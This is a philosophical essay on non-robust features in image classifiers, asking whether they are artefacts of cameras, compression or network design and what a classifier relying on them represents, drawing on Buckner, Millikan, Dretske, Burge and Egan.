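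How much a participant's agreement with the network shows depends on the list of labels. Suppose there are two choices, and colour alone rules out the wrong one for half of the images. A participant who uses colour when it helps and guesses otherwise will agree with the network 75% of the time, without noticing anything finer than colour. High agreement shows more when the wrong labels are similar to the right one, as when the choices are two breeds of dog. The instructions also matter, because someone who can guess how a computer would label a pattern does not necessarily see the object in it.

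The meaningless patterns are also very different from the faint changes in the relabelling experiments. People could see the patterns clearly and were trying to interpret them. Their success shows that some strange-looking network decisions make sense to people, but it provides little evidence about features that change an image by only a few brightness steps.

Even if people could learn to see every non-robust feature, that would not show where the features come from. People and networks receive the same processed file, so both can detect something that was never in front of the camera. For example, anyone can see the block edges in a heavily compressed JPEG, although they are not part of the scene.

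## Artefacts as a category between signal and noise

Buckner proposes that at least some non-robust features are artefacts, meaning systematic, reproducible patterns that arise in a signal when an instrument interacts with the world. For example, the block edges in a compressed photograph fall every eight pixels, so they are not noise, but they are not part of the scene either. Buckner thinks that the debate about non-robust features has neglected artefacts. Critics have treated the features as accumulated noise, and defenders as real patterns in the data.

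Unlike noise, an artefact can be useful for prediction, but people who don't know how it arose can easily draw the wrong conclusion from it. One of Buckner's examples is lens flare, the bright spots and streaks that appear in a photograph when a strong light shines into the lens. The flare is a good clue to the light's position and brightness, but its shape and colour depend as much on the lens as on the light. It doesn't fool us because we know what causes it. We have no comparable explanation for most non-robust features, so Buckner thinks we could lose useful information by discarding them and be misled by relying on them.

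### The Doppler effect, checkerboards and the Gibbs phenomenon

A train's horn sounds higher as the train approaches and lower as it moves away. Suppose the horn vibrates 440 times a second, the train travels at 30 metres a second and sound travels at 340. A listener beside the track hears 440 × 340/310, or about 483 vibrations a second, before the train passes, and 440 × 340/370, or about 404, afterwards. The horn vibrates at the same rate throughout, though someone who had never heard of the Doppler effect might conclude that its note had changed. A listener who understands the effect can calculate the train's speed from the two frequencies, as 340 × (483 − 404)/(483 + 404), or about 30 metres a second. Weather forecasters use the same kind of shift to measure speed.

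Buckner's second example comes from neural networks that generate pictures. These networks start from a coarse grid of numbers and enlarge it in steps called deconvolutions. Each step multiplies every number by a small patch of weights and adds the result to the larger picture. The patches are placed a fixed distance apart, called the stride. If a patch is three pixels wide and the stride is two, neighbouring patches overlap at every second pixel. When all the numbers and weights are 1, a row of the output is 2, 1, 2, 1, although the input was uniform. In two dimensions the overlaps multiply, and the output is a fine checkerboard of 4s, 2s and 1s. Once engineers knew the cause, they could reduce the pattern by enlarging the grid first and then processing every pixel in the same way.

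Image classifiers can produce a version of this artefact too. Many of them shrink a picture by moving a patch of weights across it with a stride of two or more. An attacker who computes a perturbation works backwards through these steps, and the backward version of such a step is a deconvolution, so the perturbation can contain a checkerboard that comes from the network's design. Engstrom and colleagues saw checkerboards when they used AlexNet, an older classifier, to repaint photographs in the style of other pictures, which also means working backwards from a network's responses to the pixels. This does not establish whether such a pattern helps to fool a classifier.

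The Gibbs phenomenon is the example that Buckner compares most closely with non-robust features. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves, which is called a Fourier series. For a signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1, the sum is

S(x) = (4/π)·[sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + …]

Just after a jump, the true value is 1, but the sum rises above it before settling down. Adding more waves moves the peak closer to the jump but hardly lowers it:

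| Waves in the sum | Height of the peak | Distance from the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.273 | 25% of a cycle |
| 5 | 1.182 | 5% |
| 25 | 1.179 | 1% |
| 125 | 1.179 | 0.2% |

As more waves are added, the height of the peak approaches about 1.179, not the correct value of 1. With N waves, the peak is always 1/(4N) of a cycle from the jump, so anyone who knows N can locate the jump exactly, but measuring the signal's strength at the peak gives a value about 18% too high. Buckner imagines doctors using a Fourier series to analyse the heart's electrical signal. The overshoot might help them distinguish the phases of a heartbeat, but they could make a serious mistake if they relied on its height to calibrate a pacemaker.

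Photographs contain similar artefacts. When JPEG compression drops the highest frequencies near a sharp edge, it leaves faint ripples beside the edge. A network could use the ripples as a sign that an edge is near, although the scene has no ripples there.

### Buckner's three cuts

Buckner wants researchers to sort features in three steps. First, they would separate features that predict reliably from those that don't, which they already do with held-out test images. Next, they would divide the predictive features into those that people can understand, which he equates with robust features, and those that people can't. Finally, they would divide the features that people can't understand into artefacts and inherent patterns in the data. He recommends treating the artefacts with more suspicion until someone can explain where they come from and how to reduce them.

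This order leaves no place for artefacts that people can see. Buckner's reason is that we can rely on our own judgment about features we can inspect. That works for lens flare, but people can see a pattern clearly without knowing its origin. Feest (2022), in *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*, discusses the mesosome, a structure that researchers saw in bacteria under the electron microscope. For some years they believed it was a previously unknown part of the cell, but it turned out that their method of preparing the samples had produced it. The third cut would be more useful if it applied to every predictive feature, visible or not.

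The two sides of the third cut also overlap if "the data" means the image files. A compression trace is an artefact, but it is also an inherent pattern in the files that would be there even if nobody had trained a network on them. The contrast makes more sense if "inherent" means that the pattern reflects something in the scene. Even then, some features belong on both sides, such as the broad bands that appear when a sensor samples the closely spaced barbs of a feather.

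Buckner does not think researchers should always reject artefacts. He points out that explanations have virtues besides being easy to understand, such as precision, accuracy, fit with existing theory and insensitivity to background conditions. A feature that people can't understand may still have enough of these to be worth using. If measurement B tracked one website's compression settings, it would be precise and accurate within one collection but very sensitive to background conditions.

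### Ensembles and containments

Buckner credits Goh with some first steps towards the third cut. Goh looked for useful non-robust features among weighted sums of pixels that separate frogs from trucks in CIFAR-10. He began by breaking the pictures down into a standard set of basic patterns. None of the non-robust patterns was useful, because they all predicted poorly. But he found two ways to combine patterns into features that were both useful and non-robust.

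The first is an ensemble, which adds up many fragile measurements that are nearly useless individually. Suppose each of 1,600 independent measurements averages 0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Each is right for only 52% of pictures. The sum of all 1,600 averages 80 or −80 with a standard deviation of 40, so it is right for 98%. If an attacker shifts every measurement by 0.1 against the label, the averages swap places and the sum is right for only 2%. (Buckner describes ensembles as robust, but Goh's are not.)

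The second is a containment, which mixes a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. The earlier mixture A + 100·C is an example, because C varies very little and is unrelated to the label.

The fixed-target relabelling experiment distinguishes the two constructions. With two classes again, the attacker shifts every measurement by 0.1 towards the target and swaps the labels. In an ensemble, each measurement that averaged −0.05 now averages 0.05, as it does in ordinary pictures of the new label's class. A network trained on the altered pictures learns the right rule and labels 98% of ordinary pictures correctly.

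In the containment, the shift moves C from 0 to 0.1 under the positive label and to −0.1 under the negative one. C then predicts the new labels almost perfectly, while A indicates the wrong label. The best linear rule for the altered pictures therefore relies almost entirely on C. Since C doesn't predict the label in ordinary pictures, the rule gets only about 46% of those right, slightly worse than guessing. Engstrom and colleagues use this reasoning to reply that containments can't explain their result, because their network labelled ordinary pictures far better than chance. Goh agrees that the experiment can distinguish the two kinds of feature, which surprises him because the formal definition can't. Ordinary networks might still use containments, but something else must account for the 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

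Buckner suggests that containments may count as unwanted artefacts, but they don't fit his own definition well, because a containment is a poor choice of sum and no instrument has added anything to the picture. Ensembles, which he thinks science might want to keep, could have any origin. The 1,600 measurements might be the texture at 1,600 points on a cat's coat, or the rounding errors in the 1,600 JPEG blocks of a picture 320 pixels square. Goh's distinction is about how a feature is put together, so it has almost no bearing on the third cut.

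### Fragile parts of visible things

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon proposed a different classification in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. Type A features are robust and usually respond to things that people recognise, such as the shape of a dog. Type B features are non-robust and respond to small parts of those things, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Type C features are also non-robust, but respond to predictive quirks of the dataset that are unrelated to the robust features.

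The researchers combined the two experiments from 2019 to find out whether Type B features exist. They trained networks on pictures relabelled with random or fixed targets, so that the networks had to rely mostly on non-robust features. They then tested these networks on pictures filtered through adversarially trained networks. Only robust features should match the labels in the filtered pictures, so a network that had learned only Type C features should do no better than chance on them. If a network does better, the non-robust features it learned probably occur together with robust ones.

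| Training pictures | CIFAR-10, filtered | ImageNet in nine groups, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Random targets | 21–23% | 24–31% |
| Fixed targets | 11–14% | 22–24% |
| Guessing evenly | 10% | 11% |

The ranges cover filtering networks that differ in robustness. The fixed-target results matter most, because any reliance on robust features would push those scores below chance. On CIFAR-10, the scores are only just above chance. The ImageNet scores look better but are harder to interpret, because dogs may again make up most of the test pictures.

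The experiment also assumes that filtering removes Type C patterns, but Crawford and colleagues' results with filtered pictures give reason to doubt this. The experiment's results are reasonable evidence that Type B features exist, but they don't show what share of non-robust features are Type B.

A fragile pattern is Type B if it occurs with something recognisable, whatever produced it. Types B and C therefore don't match the two sides of Buckner's third cut, though they are easy to mistake for them. For example, when software sharpens a picture of a cat, it leaves a thin bright line along the edge of the ear. The line occurs with a robust feature, because it appears wherever the ear does, but the cat itself has no such line.

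| | Goes together with a visible shape | Independent of visible shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Comes from the animal | Fine edge of an ear | Slight difference in how much light the coat scatters |
| Comes from processing | Bright line that sharpening adds to the ear | Rounding errors from compression across the whole picture |

Evidence for Type B features therefore supports the left-hand column but not the top row. It makes perturbations less mysterious by linking them to ears and noses, but it doesn't rule out artefacts.

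### Whether the cause or the purpose makes something an artefact

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an artefact, in the everyday sense, is something people made on purpose. Experimental scientists use the word for results that don't reflect the natural phenomena under study. Buckner defines artefacts only by how the patterns arise, but he admits that the concept is hard to define precisely, because people also apply it to patterns they don't want.

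Taken literally, the causal definition covers too much. The edge of a cat's ear in a photograph is also a systematic, reproducible pattern that arises when an instrument interacts with the world. Counting only patterns that would disappear if the camera skipped a step would still include too much. Most cameras record one of the three colour values at each pixel and fill in the other two in a later step, and nobody would call those two values artefacts. We need to know what a picture is for to decide which steps distort it and which ones complete it.

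Defining artefacts as unwanted patterns has its own problems. Buckner mentions that a fan counted 721 lens flares in a *Star Trek* film. The director, J. J. Abrams, wanted them to suggest a future too bright for the camera to contain, so by this definition they would not be artefacts. Yet a viewer who mistook one for a weapon's beam would be wrong about the scene, whatever Abrams wanted.

The philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen combine the two ideas. According to the Washington University in St. Louis article *One researcher's artifact is another's result*, their work began when Dan-Cohen watched biologists at Princeton struggle for months to convince reviewers that their main finding was not an artefact. Craver and Dan-Cohen hold that an artefact involves a causal process that disrupts the normal link between an observation and what someone wants to learn about.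 The right link depends on what that person wants to learn. For example, kidney stones make an ultrasound image sparkle. The sparkles are an artefact to an anatomist, because nothing in the kidney looks like that, but to a doctor they are a sign that something is scattering the sound.

Whether a pattern is an artefact depends on the question being asked, but it is not a matter of taste, because once the question is fixed, there is a fact about whether the pattern misleads. Compression traces in a photograph are an artefact for someone studying cats, but they may be the best evidence available to an investigator checking whether someone has altered the file.

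Feest goes further and applies the word to conclusions. In her account, an experimental result is the conclusion of an inference from data, and the inference depends on background assumptions about how the data arose. An experimental artefact is the conclusion that researchers reach when one of those assumptions is false. For measurement B, the inference might run:

1. If B differs between pictures of cats and dogs, and nothing but the animals caused the difference, then cats and dogs differ in some way that B measures.
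2. Nothing but the animals caused the difference.
3. B differs between the two sets of pictures.
4. So cats and dogs differ in some way that B measures.

If one website's software caused the difference, the second premise is false and the conclusion is an artefact. B is only a number, and it would also support a sound inference that the cat pictures had been through different software. The more modest claim that B predicts the labels in this collection doesn't need the second premise, so a high test score can be genuine even when a claim about fur based on it is an artefact.

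Feest wrote about experiments in psychology, but her account suits image features well. It lets researchers ask which claims a feature supports, without deciding once and for all whether the feature is an artefact. It also handles mixed cases, since she points out that a variable can be a nuisance for one question and a finding for another. The darkness of badger pictures is a nuisance to someone comparing badgers' coats with cats', but a finding for someone studying when badgers are active. However, her usage differs from the ordinary one, since people call lens flares and mesosomes artefacts without having any inference in mind.

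None of these accounts would let a computer find artefacts from test accuracy alone. WashU's *Experimental Artifacts and Scientific Realism*, the abstract of a cancelled talk, argues that we can't define an artefact as a failure to fit the observations, because we avoid artefacts in order to make contact with reality. An abstract is thin support, but measurement B illustrates the point well.

### Camera, collection and network

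Buckner's examples arise in different places. The Doppler effect happens in the air, before the sound reaches any instrument, so the shifted note belongs to the scene if the scene includes everything that determines what arrives at the lens or microphone. Lens flare comes from the camera, and checkerboard patterns come from a network. When he applies the idea to classifiers, he is mostly concerned with patterns that the network's own processing creates. Interference between features in superposition is a good candidate for this kind of artefact, because it is systematic and depends on both the picture and how the network stores its features.

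Patterns that come from how people assemble a dataset fit the definition of an artefact least well. Suppose someone removed the blurred cats from a dataset but kept the blurred dogs. No instrument added a pattern to any picture, and a feature that measures sharpness is correct about every one of them. Only the correlation between sharpness and the label is misleading, and it exists across the dataset rather than in any single picture. Statisticians call this selection bias. Springer and colleagues mean something close to this correlation by "artifacts" in a dataset, so their evidence about Type C features has little bearing on artefacts in Buckner's sense.

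The differences matter in practice because each origin calls for a different remedy.

| Origin | Example | Change that should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging chain | Bright line along an edge after sharpening | Process the same raw measurements without sharpening |
| Collection | Blurred pictures missing from one class | Choose pictures with the same range of sharpness in both classes |
| Network | Overlap between stored features | Retrain with more room in each layer |

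Buckner recommends finding out which network designs and settings produce which kinds of feature. This should work well for the last row, as it did for checkerboards. It would be less informative about the first two rows, because the bright lines and the missing pictures are in the training set regardless of the network.

### Agreement among networks

Buckner's other method for detecting artefacts is triangulation, which he takes from sociology. Sociologists have no perfectly reliable way to find out what people think, so they ask the same question by several methods and put more trust in an answer that keeps coming up. Buckner suggests that researchers could similarly train many kinds of network on the same data. A feature that appears in all of them is less likely to be an artefact.

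Suppose one network responds to a faint pattern and four others turn out to respond to it too. If the pattern is a quirk that each network has an independent 0.1 chance of developing, the chance that all four share it is 0.0001. If the pattern is in the image files and each network has a 0.9 chance of learning it, the chance is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The agreement therefore favours the second explanation by more than 6,000 to 1. But it doesn't help to show whether fur or compression put the pattern there, because the chance is 0.66 either way.

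Sociologists who use both interviews and questionnaires collect new data with each method. Training five networks on one set of pictures is more like asking five people to analyse the same stack of questionnaires. If a question is badly worded, the problem will affect all five analyses.

Agreement between laboratories can be weaker evidence when they share a procedure, as a psychology experiment that Feest discusses shows. In 1988, Fritz Strack and colleagues reported that people found cartoons slightly funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which uses some of the same muscles as a smile. In 2016, researchers repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories and could not reproduce the effect. All 17 followed a common protocol that had added a camera and told participants that it was filming them. In 2018, another group ran the experiment with and without the camera and found the effect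 only without it. If the camera explains the 2016 result, the laboratories agreed partly because they had all made the same change.

Even the independence of the networks' quirks is doubtful, because every network with the same uneven stride is prone to the same checkerboard pattern, and the superposition experiments showed that separately trained networks can share the same interference. The overshoot in a Fourier series can also pass the test if it is applied carelessly. Sums of 25 and 125 waves agree on the overshoot's height to three decimal places, and it disappears only with a different method, such as averaging the successive sums instead of using the last one. Buckner recognises that researchers who don't know which settings produce an artefact won't know which ones to vary.

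Disagreement between networks is no more decisive than agreement about whether a feature is real. Springer and colleagues made test pictures that contained mainly what one CIFAR-10 network responded to, then showed them to a separately trained ordinary network. It labelled 58.3% of them correctly when the first network was also ordinary, but 79.9% when the first had been through mild adversarial training. They infer that networks share fewer non-robust features than robust ones. This would count against non-robust features by the standard of triangulation, but the researchers suggest that each network may learn a different selection of the many fine details that distinguish a dog from a cat. One network might respond to the texture of the nose and another to the edges of the ears, and both features would be real properties of the dog.

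Triangulation would be much more informative if each network were trained on different pictures. Five networks trained on five collections, from different cameras and websites, could not all have picked up the compression settings of one site. They could still all have picked up the effects of a habit common to most photographers, such as photographing lions from a distance.

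## What a network that relies on such features represents

Even if researchers found out where measurement B comes from, whether fur or one website's compression, they would still have to decide what the answer "dog" means when a network bases it on B. We normally treat the answer as a claim that the picture shows a dog, which is mistaken if the picture shows a cat. Philosophers use the word "content" for what must be true for a representation to be correct. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on interpreting AI systems, distinguishes content from the vehicle, the part of the network that does the representing. Its example is a vision model that might represent dogs or might only represent fluffy-looking things.

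The word "representation" has more than one sense, which can obscure the question of what a network represents. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) distinguishes a functional sense, used for activation patterns in networks and brains, from a relational sense, used for something that stands for something else. Researchers can find a pattern of the first kind without showing what it stands for, if anything. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, addresses a different question, whether a whole network can serve scientists as a model of what they study, and concludes that generic networks fall short. Such a network could still have states that stand for things, just as a cat's brain presumably has states that stand for mice without being a scientific model of them.

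### The sceptical argument

A sceptic might argue that a network like this doesn't represent dogs at all:

1. The network's "dog" output depends on a non-robust feature.
2. A state represents whatever it tracks, meaning whatever it reliably varies with.
3. The non-robust feature is not a property of dogs.
4. So the "dog" output does not represent dogs.

A network's output often depends on a non-robust feature, but only partly. In the example of A and B, the best linear rule adds A and 200·B, and answers "cat" if the sum is positive and "dog" if it is negative. An average dog picture has A = −1 and B = −0.02, which gives −1 − 4 = −5. B supplies four-fifths of this score, and the robust measurement A supplies the rest. If a state represents whatever it tracks, this output should represent a mixture of A and B, and A might well be a property of dogs.

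Whether B is a property of dogs depends on what it measures. If B measures fur, it is a property of dogs, and the argument fails at that point. The argument also fails there if B measures a relation between the dog and the camera, such as distance, and we count such relations as properties of dogs. If B measures one website's compression, it is not a property of dogs, and this part of the argument is correct.

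The claim that a state represents whatever it tracks is the most problematic, because the output tracks many things at once. It varies with the animal, the light from the animal, the pixel values and the network's own score. The correlation is tighter for the things closer to the output, since each step in between can introduce errors. If the output represented whatever it tracked most reliably, it would represent the network's own score and could never be wrong. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about interpreting networks, uses the example of a neural state that is tightly correlated with pictures of the actress Halle Berry. If the state also occurred in response to someone else, we could call that an error or conclude that the state had never represented only her. We can't decide between these from the correlation alone.

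### Seeing depth with two flat images

People also rely on patterns in their sensory input that are not properties of the things they see. Our eyes are about 6.5 centimetres apart, so they receive slightly different images. The lines of sight from the two eyes meet at an angle of about 3.7 degrees at a point one metre away, and about 1.9 degrees at a point two metres away. The resulting mismatch between the images, called binocular disparity, helps us see which point is nearer, although it is a property of the pair of retinal images and not of either point by itself.

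A state doesn't always represent what it tracks. Stereo vision tracks disparity, the difference between the two eyes' images, but it represents depth. When a 3-D film creates disparity on a flat screen, we say that viewers seem to see a ball in front of the screen where there is none. This is an illusion only if their visual state represents depth, since a state that represented disparity would be correct.

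Philosophers call the things in the scene distal and the sensory input proximal. According to Burge and Burge (2022), the standard view in vision science is that perception represents distal properties, not properties of the image on the retina. Distal properties include relational ones, such as an object's orientation relative to the viewer. So a network might represent dogs by using a faint pattern in the file, just as people represent depth by using disparity.

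Disparity is fragile too, so the comparison still holds despite B's fragility. On a screen 30 centimetres away with pixels a tenth of a millimetre wide, moving one eye's image by one pixel changes the disparity by about a sixtieth of a degree. Many people can see the difference in depth produced by an even smaller change in disparity.

The comparison works less well when the link between the pattern and the animal is accidental. Depth produces disparity by geometry wherever the viewer goes, whereas a website's compression settings go with cats only because of who uploaded what. Suppose a museum hangs all its landscapes in gold frames and all its portraits in black ones. A visitor could sort the paintings by their frames and still use the word "landscape" to mean landscape, having learned it elsewhere. A network that has learned "landscape" only from this museum has no such background. If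 its output means "landscape" and not "gold frame", something other than the correlation must give it that meaning.

### A dog photograph that a network labels "cat"

Take an average dog picture and shift both measurements by 0.1 towards "cat". A rises to −0.9 and B to 0.08, so the score is −0.9 + 16 = 15.1. That is three times the score of an average cat picture, although a person still sees a dog. Whether the network has made a mistake depends on what "cat" means:

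| Possible content of the "cat" output | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The picture shows a cat | False |
| The picture has a positive value of B | True |
| The people who labelled the collection would label this picture "cat" | False |
| In the collection, most pictures with a positive B have the label "cat" | True |
| In the collection, most pictures with B as high as this have the label "cat" | Unclear |

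The last three rows are different interpretations of "would be labelled cat in this collection". The people who labelled the pictures looked at whole animals, and they would see a dog. But a positive B goes with the label "cat" about 98% of the time. The exact value of 0.08 doesn't settle the label, because only about one cat picture in a billion would have a B that high, so a real collection contains no such pictures from which to calculate a frequency.

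Whether "labelled cat" is true of an image also depends on the choice of collection. In the training set that Ilyas and colleagues relabelled, a perturbed dog image like this one could have the label "cat", so the description would be true of it.

If the output "cat" means only that the non-robust feature B is positive, most successful attacks don't cause any error, because the attacker has changed B and the network has detected the change. When we say that an attack "fools" a network, we assume that the output is about animals, or at least about how people would label them. An adversarial bug would cause an error even if the output were only about B, because it exploits an irregularity in one network's weights and can produce the answer "cat" while B is still negative.

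### Indication and function

Philosophers have proposed several theories of what decides between these contents. Dretske based his on information in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He held that a signal carries the information that something is a cat only if the probability that it is a cat, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, is 1. An output based on B is right for 98% of pictures, so it doesn't carry the information that the picture shows a cat. It does carry the information that the score is positive. Dretske's definition therefore favours content close to the pixels, where correlations can be perfect.

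In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske combined correlation with function, so that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A fuel gauge responds to the height of a float in the tank, but people install it to show how much fuel is left. If the float gets stuck, the gauge misrepresents the fuel level, even though its needle matches the float exactly. Similarly, if the "cat" output has the function of indicating cats, then producing it for the perturbed dog is an error. This account requires an explanation of where the function comes from. People give a gauge its function, but it is less obvious that anyone gives a network's internal states theirs.

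In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argued that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation and function fails, but in a way that suggests a better theory. One difficulty for any such combination is that a state can have a useful function and still be a poor indicator. Millikan (1990) describes a fly with such a state in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*.

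Male hoverflies hover in one place and dart after passing females. The male responds to a spot moving across his retina. He turns by the spot's angle from the centre, minus a tenth of its speed in degrees per second, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the spot is a female at the usual distance and speed, this turn puts him on course to meet her. Pebbles, distant birds and tiny midges also trigger this response, and the target is only very occasionally a female. His internal state is therefore weak evidence that a female is there.

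Millikan argues that the mechanism's history fixes its purpose. Hoverflies have it because it made their male ancestors turn this way and so brought males and females together. A male that chases a pebble has followed the rule about the spot perfectly but has not achieved the rule's purpose. A network could likewise respond to B exactly as its training shaped it to and still fail at the task it was trained for.

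Millikan offers this as a solution to a puzzle from Saul Kripke that resembles Goodman's "grue". Kripke invented "quus", an operation that gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only added smaller numbers has behaved just as a person following the quus rule would. We can't tell which rule they mean to follow from what they are disposed to do either, because people are disposed to make mistakes in arithmetic. Millikan answers that a rule sets a standard when following it is a purpose. In her view, the most basic purposes are biological, and they are fixed by the things past mechanisms did that explain why those mechanisms spread.

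### Training as a history

Teleological theories of mental content usually take a thing's function to be what it was selected for, by natural selection or some similar process, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry of that name. Training may be such a process, because it adjusts a network's weights to reduce errors. Millikan (*In Defense of Proper Functions*, 1989) also allows for derived functions, which things get from the functions of the devices that produce them. A network's output could then have the function of identifying cats because engineers used the training procedure to make a cat detector.

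The training procedure can favour answers that the engineers did not want. Suppose 3% of the training pictures labelled "dog" show wolves. A network that answers "dog" for these wolves has a lower training error than one that answers "wolf". If the output's function comes from the training procedure alone, the output seems to mean "people labelled this a dog", and the answer is correct. The answer is wrong if the function comes from what the engineers wanted.

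The second network in the fixed-target relabelling experiment is a more extreme case. Cat comes just after bird in CIFAR-10's list of classes, so nearly every training picture labelled "cat" showed a perturbed bird. The network reduced its training error by answering "cat" in response to the perturbation, and no clear picture of a cat contributed to this. Going by this history, the output's function is to detect the pattern that the first network associated with cats. The network's success on ordinary pictures suggests that this pattern is a useful sign of cats, but it could be one without meaning "cat".

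Even a complete history may not determine a single content. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* discusses this as the indeterminacy problem, which has made many philosophers doubt that functions can settle content. The usual example is a frog that snaps at small dark moving things, most of which are flies. Its ancestors survived because they caught small dark things that were also food, so selection seems to support "small dark thing" and "food" equally. Similarly, during ordinary training, a positive value of B, a picture of a cat and the label "cat" nearly always occurred together.

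Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains a signal's truth condition in terms of how its users respond to it. A monkey's alarm call is true in the circumstances where the other monkeys' response would be appropriate to their survival. If they respond by climbing a tree, the call is true when there is a predator that they can escape by climbing. The user of a classifier's output is the person or program that acts on it. If an app files the perturbed dog in a folder called "Cats", the picture is in the wrong place, so the output was false. If B measures compression, an investigator could use the same network to find out which website a picture came from. The same output would then mean "from site 1", and would be true if the picture came from that site.

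In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea works out what a system's internal states represent by asking which of their correlations explain its success at a task that evolution, learning or a designer has given it. If B measures fur, its correlation with cats' coats explains why the network recognises cats. If B measures compression, the explanation also has to mention the website, and the network's success looks more like recognising where pictures came from. On Shea's approach, the origin of a feature therefore affects what it represents, even when training and test scores are the same.

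### Perceptual constancy

Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) uses a different criterion for representation, perceptual constancy, which is the ability to register the same property in the world while the sensory input changes. If white paper reflects 80% of the light that falls on it, grey paper reflects 20%, and sunlight is ten times as bright as shade, then grey paper in the sun sends two and a half times as much light to the eye as white paper in the shade. People still usually see the white paper as lighter, because their visual system allows for the difference in illumination. On Burge's view, a state that registered only the amount of light reaching the eye would not be a perception of anything in the world.

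Suppose B measures fur, and the images come from two websites, the second of which uses software that halves every difference in fine detail. B averages 0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs on the first site, but 0.01 and −0.01 on the second. A network with constancy would estimate the smoothing from other signs in the picture, then double the second site's values to recover the same measurement of fur. A network that used B uncorrected would be measuring something about the file. If B measured compression itself, no such correction could turn it into a measurement of fur.

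Researchers have found that encoders are sensitive to camera type, but not every such sensitivity is a failure of constancy. A network may retain information about the camera without this affecting which animal it recognises, just as someone can notice that a room is dim and still see that the paper is white. Constancy fails when a change of camera makes the network represent pictures of the same scene as less similar than pictures of different scenes.

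A perturbation that makes the network fail doesn't by itself show that the network lacks constancy, since human constancy also fails in illusions. Burge's test concerns the ordinary range of cameras, lighting and distances. By that test, a network could well represent large shapes without representing anything with B.

### Inner layers and the output

People name a network's output and act on it, and this use can make the output represent cats, whatever features the network relies on. People don't use inner states this way. Later layers use them only to compute a label, and no engineer chose what they should represent. The same network can therefore have an output that represents cats and an inner state that represents a website's image compression.

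In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a theory on which a signal's content depends on its users. A word embedding is a list of numbers that an algorithm assigns to a word based on the words that appear near it. Mallory concludes that an embedding's descriptive content is a set of facts about the contexts in which the word appears. The embedding for "cat" would then be about how people use the word, not about the animals. He also distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. Image classifiers differ because their input comes from scenes, but his conclusion suggests how their inner states could represent only facts about the dataset, such as what pictures labeled "cat" tend to be like.

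The table compares what three approaches suggest about an inner state that carries the value of B. The third column covers the case where B results from interference between features stored in the same layer.

| | B measures fur | B measures compression | B comes from interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function of indicating | A cat's kind of fur | One website's settings | No single property |
| Training history | Fur, as a sign of the label | Settings, as a sign of the label | Nothing, if the overlap is a by-product |
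| Constancy | Fur, if the network corrects for changes of camera | Nothing in the scene | Nothing in the scene |

The case is invented, and defenders of the theories might disagree about the details of how they apply to it. A heart makes noise as it beats, but its function is to pump blood. Interference would similarly be a by-product if training kept the crowded arrangement of features because of the features and not because of the overlaps between them.

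When the network misclassifies the perturbed dog image, its inner state is false if it represents a cat's kind of fur, because the animal still has a dog's coat. The state is also false if it represents one website's settings and the picture came from the other site. If the state has no content, only the output can be mistaken. The same wrong answer can therefore arise with or without a false inner state.

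### Whether content explains anything

The philosopher Frances Egan doubts that there is a fact about what a system represents. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (Heemskerk, 2025) sets out her argument. Scientists might say that a brain area represents faces, but they could equally have said face-like shapes, or two dots above a curved line, because all three vary with the area's activity. Egan thinks they choose "face" because it helps readers see the point of the research. In her view, a full explanation needs only the mathematical function that the area computes, how the area computes it, and the things in the environment that normally vary with the area's states. The content "face" is a useful gloss on this explanation but not part of it.

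The dispute also applies to image classifiers, since *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers who study the inner workings of AI systems have borrowed many of their methods from cognitive science. For B, Egan's explanation would include the weights applied to each pixel and how the weighted sum varies with fur or with compression.

Under Egan's standards, a difference in content must affect what the system does or how it does it, and something other than the scientists' convenience must determine the content. Heemskerk accepts these standards and argues that some research meets them. His example is Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition, where he argues that the content depends on which differences the system itself encodes and decodes.

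Whether B measures fur or compression affects what a system does, so the difference is more than a matter of presentation. On a site that uses one compression setting for every animal, B stays useful if it measures fur that the site's files preserve, but not if it measures compression. Egan could reply that her explanation already covers this, because it includes what B normally varies with. The disagreement is then mostly about whether to call that relation content. However, a list of correlations isn't enough to show that the network's output for a perturbed dog image is an error, so anyone who wants to explain it as an error also needs a standard of correctness.

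### Concepts and their proxies

Boge (2024) argues in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that networks do not yet have concepts but do have something that can stand in for them. He takes a concept to be a fairly stable but revisable representation that can combine with others and so help to explain its owner's behaviour. One of his examples is Alex, a parrot who could say whether two objects had the same colour or shape, even when the objects were new to him. Some philosophers explain this by crediting Alex with a small set of linked concepts.

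A functional concept proxy is anything that plays the same causal roles as a concept in one set of tasks but not in some others. Boge's evidence includes a 2018 experiment by Bau and colleagues on a network that generates pictures. They identified units associated with trees, and the more of these units they switched off, the fewer trees appeared. The units played the causal role that a concept of trees would play in drawing a landscape. But the network also had units that produced stray marks such as greyish-violet smudges, and switching these off improved the pictures.

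Boge infers that the network had learned correlations between pixel patterns, since nobody who understood bedrooms would think a meaningless smudge belongs with a bed. But the smudges might be a by-product of how the network generates images, like the checkerboard patterns that deconvolutions cause. In that case, we could learn little from them about what the tree units represent.

Boge draws a similar lesson from a well-known attack that made a network label a panda a gibbon. He finds it strained to say that the network has an alien concept, unlike any of ours. If a convicted criminal on the run got past a police officer by putting on a little make-up, he writes, we would wonder whether something was wrong with the officer rather than explain it by saying that the officer had alien concepts.

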